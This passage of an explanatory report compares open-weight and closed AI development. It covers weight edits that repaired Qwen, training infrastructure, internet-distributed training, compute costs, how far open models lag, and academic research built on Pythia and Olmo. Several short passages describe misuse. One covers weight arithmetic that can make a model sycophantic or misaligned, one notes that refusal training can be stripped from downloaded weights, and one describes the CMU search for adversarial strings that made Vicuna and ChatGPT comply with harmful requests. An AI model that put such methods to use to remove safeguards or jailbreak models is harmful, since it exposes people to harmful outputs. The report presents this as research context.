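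| MATH-500 score | 7.9% → 48.1% | 6.7% → 58.1% |
| Answers reaching the limit | 93.0% → 33.1% | 93.3% → 32.7% |

Fixing a fault in a model doesn't always require retraining, and a tiny edit can sometimes have a large effect. But two edits in different parts of the model had similar effects, so it is hard to say that the fault was in either place. Claude's edit made the model less likely to write "Wait" and more likely to end its reasoning. It also made the choice of each word more random, which a user can do by changing a setting. The added randomness alone accounted for 28% of the gain in maths.

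The repairs were also incomplete, as Seger and colleagues would have expected. About a third of the answers still reached the length limit. In Kundu's version, most of these were long stretches of reasoning that were cut off, rather than loops as before.

Two critics argued that Takehi and colleagues had oversold their result. Honnibal (2026), in *'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, pointed out that Astra had written Python programs to work on Qwen, rather than simply reading its weights. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, objected that Qwen had one specific problem that kept it from finishing, and had not been bad at maths to begin with.

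Goedecke's objection fits what happened with Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops but is weak at maths. Before editing, it scored 9.2% on the same problems. Claude had access to all of Gemma's weights and used 24 batches of practice problems, but the model scored 8.3% after Claude's final edit, a difference that could be due to chance. Astra had not found a useful edit either. Phi-4 and Qwen already had the ability to do what their users wanted, but something was interfering with it. Gemma lacked the ability, and neither Claude nor Astra could add it by inspecting and editing the weights.

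### Three meanings of robustness

"Robust" can describe code that doesn't crash, a model that behaves reliably on unusual input, or safeguards that still work after someone modifies the model. The evidence that openness improves robustness is good only for code.

| Meaning | Effect of openness so far |
| --- | --- |
| Code that doesn't crash | Probably better: open programs did well in most comparisons, and outsiders have fixed the files around several models |
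| A model that behaves reliably on unusual input | Unproven: outsiders have improved particular models, but nobody seems to have shown that open models are more reliable than similar closed ones |
| Safeguards that survive modification | Worse: anyone with the weights can try to remove them |

The repairs to Qwen don't settle the question about unusual input, since the model was failing on ordinary maths problems. Access to weights does make some research on reliability possible. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes a way to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users. Researchers fine-tune one copy of the model to be sycophantic and another to be the opposite, then subtract the second set of changes from the first. If a weight rises by 0.03 in the sycophantic copy and falls by 0.01 in the other, the difference is 0.04. Subtracting some multiple of these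 differences from the original weights makes the model less sycophantic, and adding it makes the model more sycophantic. The researchers also used the method to make a model misaligned, so people can use the same access to make a model's behaviour worse.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute notes that some safety research, including part of its own, needs access to the weights, and that open models give users a stable base that no provider can change or withdraw. That permanence is a drawback for safeguards. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo this easily. If someone finds a weakness in a closed model's safeguards, however, its developer can strengthen them for every user.

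## Can an open project reach the scale that AGI needs?

An open project can roughly match the big companies on software, because most of the basic programs for training and running large models are already public. Computation is much harder to get. Research groups, public supercomputing centers and volunteers have trained large models in the open, but with roughly a hundredth to a thousandth of the computation used for the largest closed ones. The open-weight models that are only months behind the best closed models come from companies that trained them in private. Nobody knows how much computation an AGI would need, so today's most capable models are the best available comparison.

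### The public software for training and serving

Before a training program can adjust a model's weights, it has to work out how much each one contributed to the error. PyTorch does this automatically from the code that defines the network, and it runs the arithmetic on many kinds of chip. A researcher can describe a new design in a few hundred lines and leave the rest to the library.

A large model doesn't fit on one chip. A common training set-up needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because it stores each weight's latest correction and some running averages as well as the weight itself. A model with 70 billion weights then takes 1.1 terabytes, more than any single chip holds. Distributed-training libraries such as DeepSpeed and TorchTitan divide the work in several ways:

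- **Data parallelism:** each group of chips has a copy of the model, trains on different examples and then averages its corrections with the other groups.
- **Model parallelism:** each chip holds only part of the model and passes its results to the next.
- **Expert parallelism:** this suits a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised parts. Different chips hold different parts.

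vLLM runs a finished model for its users. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens so that it needn't recompute them. Older software reserved one long stretch of memory for each conversation and left much of it empty. vLLM hands out small blocks as they are needed, so the same chips can serve more people at once.

Closed laboratories rely on a good deal of open-source software. OpenAI announced in 2020 that it was standardising on PyTorch, and it has used Ray, an open-source program that coordinates work across many machines, to train its largest models. Google trains Gemini with JAX, its own open-source alternative to PyTorch. These companies also add their own private software, and outsiders can't tell how much of their advantage comes from it.

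The public tools can now train very large models. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes how developers used them to train a model with about a trillion weights on shared European computers. But the tools still have gaps. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, used JAX to train a model with 535 billion weights in 2026. JAX had no mature software for expert parallelism on Nvidia chips, so the team wrote its own, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026).

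Marin's engineers also ran into a numerical error in a calculation split across chips. It appeared in about one run in ten, and within those runs in only one step in 10,000. Dial (2026) says in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the team caught such problems by using the hardware as much as possible in the month before launch and looking through many plots by hand. Anyone can download the software, but finding a fault like this takes experienced staff and many chips to test on.

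### Why chips are harder to share than code

A thousand programmers can work on different parts of Linux in different months, and copying the result costs almost nothing. A training run needs much closer coordination. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so all the chips have to combine their corrections before they go on, and one slow or broken chip can hold up the rest.

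The amount of arithmetic is also enormous. A common rule of thumb is

operations = 6 × weights in use per token × training tokens

Marin's model uses 23 billion of its weights for each token, and the team planned to train it on 18.75 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, the training would take about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, close to the 2.7 × 10^24 that Huxiu reports. A home graphics card that managed 50 trillion operations a second would need about 1,600 years to finish the training.

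Thousands of home computers could share the arithmetic, but their internet connections would become the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates the delay for a model like DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, exchanging a full set of corrections to the weights would take about eight days. The training run had about 235,000 steps, each requiring an exchange, so communication alone would take 5,000 years.

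### Grants, public supercomputers and gifts

In 2022 more than a thousand researchers in a collaboration called BigScience built BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights. Most volunteered their time, but the French state provided the computing power. Its grant, worth about €3 million, let them use 384 Nvidia A100 chips on the public supercomputer Jean Zay for nearly four months. BigScience's working groups planned the model in public and posted logs while it trained.

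BLOOM is good evidence that a large collaboration can organise a training run once somebody supplies the machine, but its design soon looked dated. It was as large as OpenAI's GPT-3 but trained on only 366 billion tokens, or about two per weight. A year later, Meta trained Llama 2 70B on nearly 29 tokens per weight.

Switzerland went further with Apertus, the national model that Mozilla praises for its openness. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training used up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips on the public supercomputer Alps and took about six million chip-hours.

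By the rule of thumb, Apertus took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026. A public supercomputer can evidently supply as much computation as a leading open-weight model of early 2026 needed. Kimi K2.5 was still far more capable than Apertus, partly because it is a mixture-of-experts model, so it could have many more weights for the same computation. The Swiss team also set itself stricter rules, such as leaving out websites that had opted out of AI training.

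Marin depends on donations. It began in 2024 on chips lent by Google, as Hall (2026) describes in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*. Its first model, with 8 billion weights, matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests. The project trained its next model, with 32 billion weights, on whatever chips were available. The training error kept jumping, and Marin's one full-time employee could not look after the run properly. The model turned out well, but Hall concluded that the project had nearly exhausted what one person and borrowed machines could do.

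Open Athena, a non-profit, then took Marin on and expanded it to ten full-time staff. The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori donated the computation for the 535-billion-weight model. According to Dial, the team had 768 GB200 chips and wanted the best model it could get by December. It allowed about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 in reserve. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, finished on 5 November 2026. Eighty days on 768 chips is about 1.5 million chip-hours, which would cost about $6 million at an assumed price of $4 an hour, excluding salaries, data and earlier experiments.

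Marin is the clearest current example of open development at a large scale. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains that the project publishes its code, data recipe and training logs, and that anyone could watch the run live. The team also published a forecast of the model's final score, based on runs 300 times smaller, so outsiders could check whether the team understood its own method. BLOOM and OLMo had already published logs and intermediate copies of their models, but Huxiu considers Marin more radical because it works in public by default. Open Athena employs all of Marin's full-time engineers, so it isn't a volunteer project as Linux once was.

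Dial describes the model as an attempt to approach the frontier rather than to become users' first choice. It is still far from the frontier in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, though it calls this estimate speculative. That is 185 times as much as Marin's run used. With the same chips, efficiency and assumed price as Marin's, a run of that size would cost about $1.1 billion.

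### How training over the internet works

If no single donor can afford a run that size, many smaller contributors might combine their machines. Most projects that do this build on DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, in which each machine trains alone for a while before the machines compare results.

Covenant-72B is the largest model trained this way over the open internet, according to Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*. Each round of its training went as follows:

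1. Every participant started with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each one trained its copy for 30 steps on its own share of the data, without sending anything.
3. It compared the new weights with the old ones to get a single net change for each weight.
4. It added changes left over from earlier rounds, divided the list into blocks of 4,096 and picked the 64 largest changes in each block.
5. It rounded each of these to one of four values, which takes 2 bits, and recorded its position in the block, which takes 12 bits.
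6. It uploaded the result. A program called a validator selected up to 20 submissions, and every participant downloaded them, averaged them and updated its copy. All the copies were then identical again.
7. Each participant kept the changes it hadn't sent and added them, slightly reduced, to the next round.

Sending all 4,096 changes in a block at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits. Sending 64 changes at 14 bits each takes 896 bits, 146 times less. For all 72 billion weights, this shrinks one upload from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Conventional training would also send a full set after every step, or 8,640 gigabytes over the 30 steps that one upload covers here, so the total reduction is about 4,400-fold.

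Participants computed for 20 minutes in each round and spent an average of 70 seconds on everything else, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues say each node uploaded at no more than 110 megabits per second. But a 2-gigabyte upload at that speed takes well over two minutes, much longer than 70 seconds, so either "node" means a single chip or the connections were faster than stated.

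Downloads are a bigger obstacle to growth. Each participant had to download about 39 gigabytes in a round with 20 submissions. That would rise to about 2 terabytes with a thousand submissions, unless some machines combined them first.

Communicating less also makes the model worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports small experiments with eight machines on 100-megabit connections. When the machines synchronised every 1,000 steps instead of every 100, they spent 85% of their time computing, up from 36%. But perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 18.7 to 28.2. Adding machines also makes training less efficient. According to Epoch AI, going from one machine to eight with DiLoCo is like losing a third of the computation. Extending that trend suggests that 10,000 machines would need about six times as much computation as a data centre for the same result.

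### What internet training has produced

Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-1 model over the internet in 2024, using up to 112 chips at 14 locations. Nous Research followed with a larger model, Consilience. Both companies chose who could take part, whereas Covenant AI let anyone with suitable hardware join.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Where it trained | Score on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
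| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Internet | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Internet | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Internet | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | Data centre | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Data centre | 65.6% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, so Consilience did no better than chance. Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on all five models. Covenant-72B did slightly worse than both data-centre models on several tests other than MMLU, and the models differed in data and training method as well as location. Still, the results suggest that the compression did little harm to performance at this size.

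However, Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, came out in March 2026, more than two and a half years after Llama 2 (July 2023), and is only about as good. By the rule of thumb, training it took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4.

An open run also has to guard against participants who send rubbish or copy someone else's work to collect the reward, in this case cryptocurrency. The validator tested samples of the submitted changes to see whether they improved the model. If a change helped more on random data than on the data its sender was supposed to use, the sender got a negative score. Covenant AI also scaled the submissions so that no single one could dominate the average.

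At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with about 17 in an average round. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy. The participants supplied computation, while Covenant AI designed the model and chose the data. Joining a run like this is different from contributing to Linux, where a newcomer needs only a cheap computer and can change the design.

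Home users may have more to offer after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developer trains it towards its better answers. Machines can generate these attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they don't have to wait for each other. Prime Intellect used this method to make INTELLECT-2, an improved version of an existing 32-billion-weight model. Epoch AI says more than 800 machines generated attempts for it, which took four times as much computation as updating the weights. Nous Research also used its internet network for Hermes 4.3, a 36-billion-weight model. Its *Introducing Hermes 4.3* compares the model with a centrally trained version.

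But Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional central cluster. Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026) reports that the company raised $130 million in July and has more than $100 million in annualised revenue from selling computing power and training tools. Although Prime Intellect is the best-known company in training models over the internet and still calls its product an "open superintelligence stack", it now looks more like a cloud provider.

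Epoch AI found that the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with five-fold for the largest runs overall. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because someone has to supply the chips:

- Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have supplied about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. That is about as much as GPT-4 needed in 2023.
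- A network with equipment worth as much as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could train a model with 3 × 10^27 operations. This would have been enough for a frontier model in late 2025.

Bitcoin reached that size because its participants earn money. An AI network would have to pay its participants too, and its customers could often get the same computation more cheaply from a data centre. Large companies can also use the same methods to link their own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), for example, came from Google DeepMind and Google Research.

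### How companies pay for models they give away

The strongest open-weight models come from companies that can afford large training runs, such as Moonshot, Amazon and Mistral. These companies have to recover the cost of training while letting others run their models.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spends $100 million training a model. Running the model costs $1 per million tokens and the company charges $1.50, so it must sell 200 trillion tokens to break even. A rival that downloads the weights has no training bill and can make a profit at $1.10. This explains the revenue thresholds in the licences of Ergo and Kimi K3. Lambert lists a similar threshold for Meta's open Muse Spark. Amazon, which rents out computers, can also earn money when customers run Ergo on its machines.

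There is plenty of demand for open models. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights. OpenRouter sees only part of the market, and heavy use doesn't guarantee a profit. That month DeepSeek raised its output price by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla describes as the first rise in the list price of an open model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term future of open models as depending more on economics than on ability.

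An open project that relies on these releases is vulnerable, because a company can stop publishing weights when its interests change, as Meta briefly did with Muse Spark.

| Model | Weights | Who supplied the computation | How open the work was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | French public supercomputer | Developed in the open |
| Apertus | 70 billion | Swiss public supercomputer | Built by Swiss institutions, then released with data and code |
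| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Participants, for a reward | Open to anyone with the chips, but one company controlled the design |
| Marin 535B | 535 billion | Huang foundation | Developed in the open |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | Moonshot | Weights released after private training |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | Amazon | Weights released after private training |
| Mistral Large 4 | About 1 trillion | Mistral | Weights released after private training |

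Total weights overstate the differences in computation, because the mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion, Ergo 55 billion and Marin 23 billion.

### How far open-weight models are behind

Three estimates put the best open-weight models three to six months behind the best public closed ones. They define the capability lag in different ways.

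| Source | Period | What it compares | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Scores on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Ergo |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Scores on its own Capabilities Index | 4 months on average, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Mozilla | September 2026 report | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |

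Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day on which a public closed model scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before the date of measurement. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so the figure depends on when it is measured. Moonshot had also offered Kimi through its API twelve days before it released the weights, when the lag was 52 days.

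Epoch AI averages over this cycle. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date when the leading model was not clearly better. Its index combines many tests and has some statistical uncertainty, so it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of these recalculations. This threshold is generous to open models and gives an average lag of four months. The lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher estimated score.

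Mozilla used data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In Mozilla's analysis, closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could, and the length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months. The lag is then

5.5 months × log₂(1.74) = 5.5 × 0.80 = 4.4 months

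Mozilla also found that the length for open models doubled faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. In Epoch AI's figures, however, the average lag grew from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Neither trend is firm enough to support a forecast.

All three estimates describe models that companies trained in private and then released, so they are not evidence that a project like BLOOM or Marin could follow the leading models as closely.

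### Why the real distance is probably larger

Developers can tune their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on the public ones and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Epoch AI cites the same pattern as a reason its own estimate may be too low. The gap also varies between abilities. Mozilla rates open models level or ahead at building websites, but behind in professional knowledge work.

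A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. In June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of model ability, a score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). If closed models advance in jumps, an open-weight model can be three months behind one leading closed model and still score far below the next.

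The largest uncertainty is how good closed laboratories' unreleased models are. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Ergo matched Claude Fable 5 in December, about six months after Anthropic released it. But Anthropic already had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public in April 2026, about two months before releasing Fable 5. If Mythos Preview was already as good as Fable 5, Ergo was about eight months behind.

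The delay between building and publishing a model affects open-weight developers too. Moonshot, for example, must have had a working Kimi K3.1 Pro before it began selling access in October. Comparing the skill of two companies would therefore require knowing when each first had a model of a given quality. But for outsiders who depend on downloads, the relevant gap is the time between the closed company's first private version and the public release of equally good weights.

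That gap could widen if a company built an AGI and kept it for its own research. Competitors would have no public model to measure themselves against, and the company could use it to develop a better successor before anyone else caught up.

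## What do academic researchers gain and contribute?

Open models let academic researchers repeat each other's experiments, examine what happens inside a model and, in a few cases, rerun part of its training. Because universities published their research, leading developers could adopt several important methods developed there. Only some of that research needed an open model. Most academics cannot afford to train a large model, so they mainly study models that others have built.

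### What each level of access allows

A researcher who can only send queries to a closed model sees its answers and little else. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is a problem because companies change their models, sometimes without announcing it. For example, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test that asked whether numbers were prime changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. Every number in the test was prime, so a model's score could fall from high to low just because its usual answer switched from yes to no. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of the GPT-3.5 versions tested, so nobody can investigate them now.

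A chat service also combines the model with hidden instructions, filters and tools such as web search, and outsiders can't tell which part produced an answer. Most services return only text, but many experiments need the probabilities the model gives to particular words. For example, a story might say that Marissa forgot her pillow on a camping trip and filled an old sweater with something to use instead. A researcher can test whether the model's text fits the physical world by checking whether it gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". The model's most likely ending, perhaps "clothes", wouldn't show how it ranks those two words.

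| Experiment | Queries only | Weights | Weights, data and checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measure performance so that others can repeat the test | Only if the provider keeps the version fixed | Yes | Yes, and researchers can check whether the test was in the training data |
| Compare the probabilities of two chosen sentences | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
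| Trace a calculation inside the model | No | Usually | Yes |
| Find out when an ability appeared in training | No | No | Yes |
| Add data partway through training and follow the effect | No | No | Yes, if the developer also saved the state of the training program |

Closed models are good enough for some research. A mathematician who gets a proof from one can check the proof without knowing how the model found it. Closed models may even be better for studying how AI affects people, because they are what most people use.

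### Pythia and Olmo

EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of models for studying training, in April 2023. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion weights. EleutherAI trained them on the same public data in the same order, so researchers could compare sizes without differences in the data affecting the results. It also saved 154 checkpoints of each model. In one early experiment, EleutherAI found that a passage's place in the training order had little effect on whether a model memorised it.

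Ai2 followed with Olmo in February 2024. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the third generation of Olmo, with models of 7 and 32 billion weights, and promises to release "every stage, checkpoint, datapoint, and dependency" needed to create them.

*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used ten checkpoints of an Olmo 2 model, from its first billion training tokens to about four trillion, to predict activity in people's brains. A difference between the predictions for the left and right sides of the brain emerged as the model learned the rules of language. The researchers couldn't have seen when this difference appeared if they'd had only the finished model. They repeated the experiment on two Pythia models to check that the result wasn't specific to Olmo.

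Other researchers study post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses the copies of Olmo that Ai2 saved after successive stages of post-training, and lists each copy's exact identifier so that others can load the same files.

Pythia is now old for a language model. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released an unofficial successor, Olmicro. Its five models range from 275 million to 2.7 billion weights and share a design and a training recipe. Researchers can start from any checkpoint and continue training with a different recipe.

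### How Olmo remembered and forgot new facts

The Open Source Initiative's example of research that needs more than weights comes from KAIST, a university in South Korea. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, wanted to see what a model learns from a single passage in the middle of its training. They worked as follows:

1. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so that Olmo could not have met them before.
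2. For each passage they prepared 15 fill-in-the-blank questions, 1,800 in all. Five repeated a sentence from the passage, five paraphrased one, and five required combining facts from several sentences.
3. They took copies of Olmo that Ai2 had saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and resumed training with the original data and settings.
4. They slipped the passages into the training data. Olmo saw a passage ten times in the same words, or in new words each time, or only once. Repeated showings were 100 training steps apart.
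5. After each step they measured the probability that Olmo gave to the missing words. They then continued ordinary training to see how much of the gain would last.

The probability jumped after Olmo saw a passage and then fell. Part of each gain lasted until the next showing, so the gains added up. The 7-billion-weight model gained more from each showing than the 1-billion-weight one. But copies from late in training, which had read more text, learned new facts no faster than early copies.

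Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. Olmo lost about as much of its gain between steps 10 and 100 after the last showing as between steps 100 and 1,000. Chang and colleagues summarised the speed as a decay constant, where a higher number means faster forgetting. These are the figures for the larger model from 500 billion tokens onwards:

| Type of question | Same words each time | New words each time |
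| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence from the passage | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrased sentence | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Facts from several sentences | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Repeating the same words produced a larger gain at first, but Olmo forgot faster, and after 2,000 steps the two methods had similar results. Chang and colleagues think this helps explain why models do better when developers remove duplicate text from the training data. Their figures support this only in part. In the copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, new wording did not change the rate of forgetting on paraphrased sentences (0.21 either way) and increased it on combined facts (0.19 compared with 0.16).

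They also suggest that a model can learn a fact only if the fact appears often enough in training. If the gap between two mentions is too long, the model loses everything it gained from the first before it reaches the second, however long training continues. That would explain why models know so little about obscure subjects. This is still a hypothesis, because Chang and colleagues estimated the point of complete forgetting by extrapolating the trend.

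To resume training properly, the researchers needed Olmo's checkpoints, the order of its data and the running averages that its training program keeps for each weight. With an open-weight model such as Llama, they could have fine-tuned the finished model on the same passages, but that wouldn't have shown how it learned during its original training. The checkpoints also saved a lot of computation. Continuing Olmo's training for 2,000 steps took about 8 billion tokens, while training a model up to the middle checkpoint would have taken 500 billion.

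### How many papers use open-weight models

Most research on language models now involves at least one open-weight model, but the share depends on which papers one counts.

| Source | Papers covered | Use of open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dong and colleagues | Language-technology papers, 2023 to June 2026 | 53.6% of papers |
| Dunivin | Papers using one family of language models, January to June 2026 | 44.0% of papers |
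| Dunivin | Papers using several families, January to June 2026 | 87.2% of papers |
| Trišović and colleagues | All sciences and all kinds of large pretrained model, since 2019 | 78% of the models that papers used |

*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examines 74,029 papers from the main archive of research on language technology. Closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic appear in 47.8% of those published since 2023, and many papers use both open and closed models.

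For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles from all fields. He treats papers involving only one model family as the better guide to researchers' preferences, because a paper that compares models will include open ones anyway. In that group, GPT's share fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026. Alibaba's Qwen gained most, reaching 22.0%, while Llama's share fell between 2025 and 2026. Researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model, after allowing for field and date. Dunivin concludes that researchers are following the supply of good Chinese models more than a commitment to open science.

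The 78% figure comes from *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) and includes the image-recognition models that many scientists use. Scientists also adapted open models more often than closed ones, in 40% of cases compared with 18%. But use of closed models grew much faster between 2020 and 2023, by 423% a year compared with 24% for open models.

Universities play a much smaller part in building models. *Position* (2025), a paper on language models in healthcare, found that companies dominated the training of both open and closed models among 201 influential ones released up to April 2024. Stanford's AI Index for 2025, which also covers other kinds of AI, credited companies with nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, up from 60% a year earlier. Universities, governments and joint projects accounted for the rest.

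### Small models and public computing

Anyone can download a large model, but running it takes hardware with enough memory to hold its weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights needs 16 gigabytes of memory and fits on a good home graphics card. One with 70 billion needs 140 gigabytes. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need 1.4 terabytes even if a researcher compressed it to half a byte per weight.

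Academics often use smaller models. Dong and colleagues found that models with 7 or 8 billion weights made up 44% of mentions of open-weight models whose size they could identify. Across the sciences, Trišović and colleagues found that the average model researchers used in 2015 was 5.4 times as large as the average new model. By 2024, the average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average model in use. Their data don't show why, but they think cost and technical difficulty are plausible reasons.

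Free weights may help poor universities less than expected. Dong and colleagues compared countries and found that a 10-percentage-point higher share of open-weight models was associated with 20–33% higher GDP per person, depending on the year. The link between wealth and closed models was weaker. This may be because paying for a few queries takes less money up front than buying a machine, but a correlation between countries can't prove it.

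Governments have tried to fill the gap with shared computing. The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), run by the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research. According to NSF, a pilot that began in 2024 has supported more than 800 projects with help from over 25 private partners, though the number of projects is a poor guide to how much computation each one received. In August 2026 NSF launched a $100 million programme for regional computing hubs, starting with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). In September it awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) $35 million over five years to set up and run a permanent operations centre.

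NSF also pays for open models directly. It is contributing $75 million, and Nvidia another $77 million, to a five-year project at Ai2 called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science, or OMAI (NSF announced the split in August 2025). Four universities help to lead it. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) marks the opening of the project's computing cluster in May 2026 and lists early results:

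- Molmo 2, a model that understands video, has 8 billion weights and beats the original 72-billion-weight Molmo on important tests.
- Olmo Hybrid mixes two kinds of neural network and in some cases needs only about half as much training data as earlier models.

Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can take 82% of the effort of building a model. A company normally keeps that work private, so its competitors repeat the same failures. If Ai2 publishes its experiments, a university with little computing power can avoid some of those failures.

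None of this money would pay to train a leading model, since a training run on the scale of Grok 4's would cost roughly $1.1 billion, seven times OMAI's whole budget. In July 2026 the US government pledged $5 billion for AI in publicly funded research, but Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that total federal spending on science is set to fall in 2027.

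### What leading developers took from universities

Universities have contributed most visibly to the software and methods behind large models. Ray, which OpenAI has used, and vLLM both began at the University of California, Berkeley. Researchers there published the code, and companies could use it without asking permission.

FlashAttention, which came mainly from Stanford in 2022, sped up attention, a central step in which a language model works out how relevant each token is to every other. For a text of 8,192 tokens, this produces about 67 million scores each time, and writing them to a chip's main memory and reading them back is slow. FlashAttention processes the scores in small blocks within the chip's faster memory and keeps only running totals. The result is the same apart from rounding. PyTorch added the method the following year, making it available to nearly every developer. FlashAttention's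 inventors needed chips and a published model design, but they didn't need access to any company's model weights.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), published by another Stanford group in 2023, did benefit from open weights. Developers often collect pairs of answers and ask people which they prefer. The usual method was to train a second model to predict these preferences and then train the main model to please it. DPO does without the second model. For each pair it reduces

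loss = −log σ(β × [log(*p*₁/*q*₁) − log(*p*₂/*q*₂)])

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the model now gives to the preferred and the rejected answer, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities it gave them before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how far the model may drift from its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, and the preferred answer has become twice as likely and the rejected answer half as likely, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

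To test DPO, the Stanford group needed models it could retrain, and it used small open ones, including a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. Meta then used DPO for Llama 3, which required only the published method. DPO is also a training stage in Olmo and, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), in a fully open model from the chip maker AMD.

Some safety findings depended more directly on openness. In 2023 a team led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used the weights of Vicuna, an open model based on Llama, to search for strings of characters that made the model comply with harmful requests. The weights let them calculate which changes to a string were most promising. Many of the strings also worked on closed models, including ChatGPT, and the companies behind those models blocked the published examples.

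It is harder to find a leading developer that adopted a finding from research on checkpoints. The Olmo memory study offered a reason for removing duplicate text, which developers were already doing. Closed companies rarely publish their training recipes, so they may have used such findings without saying so. On the available evidence, this research has helped more with explaining models than with improving them.

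### How far researchers can depend on these models

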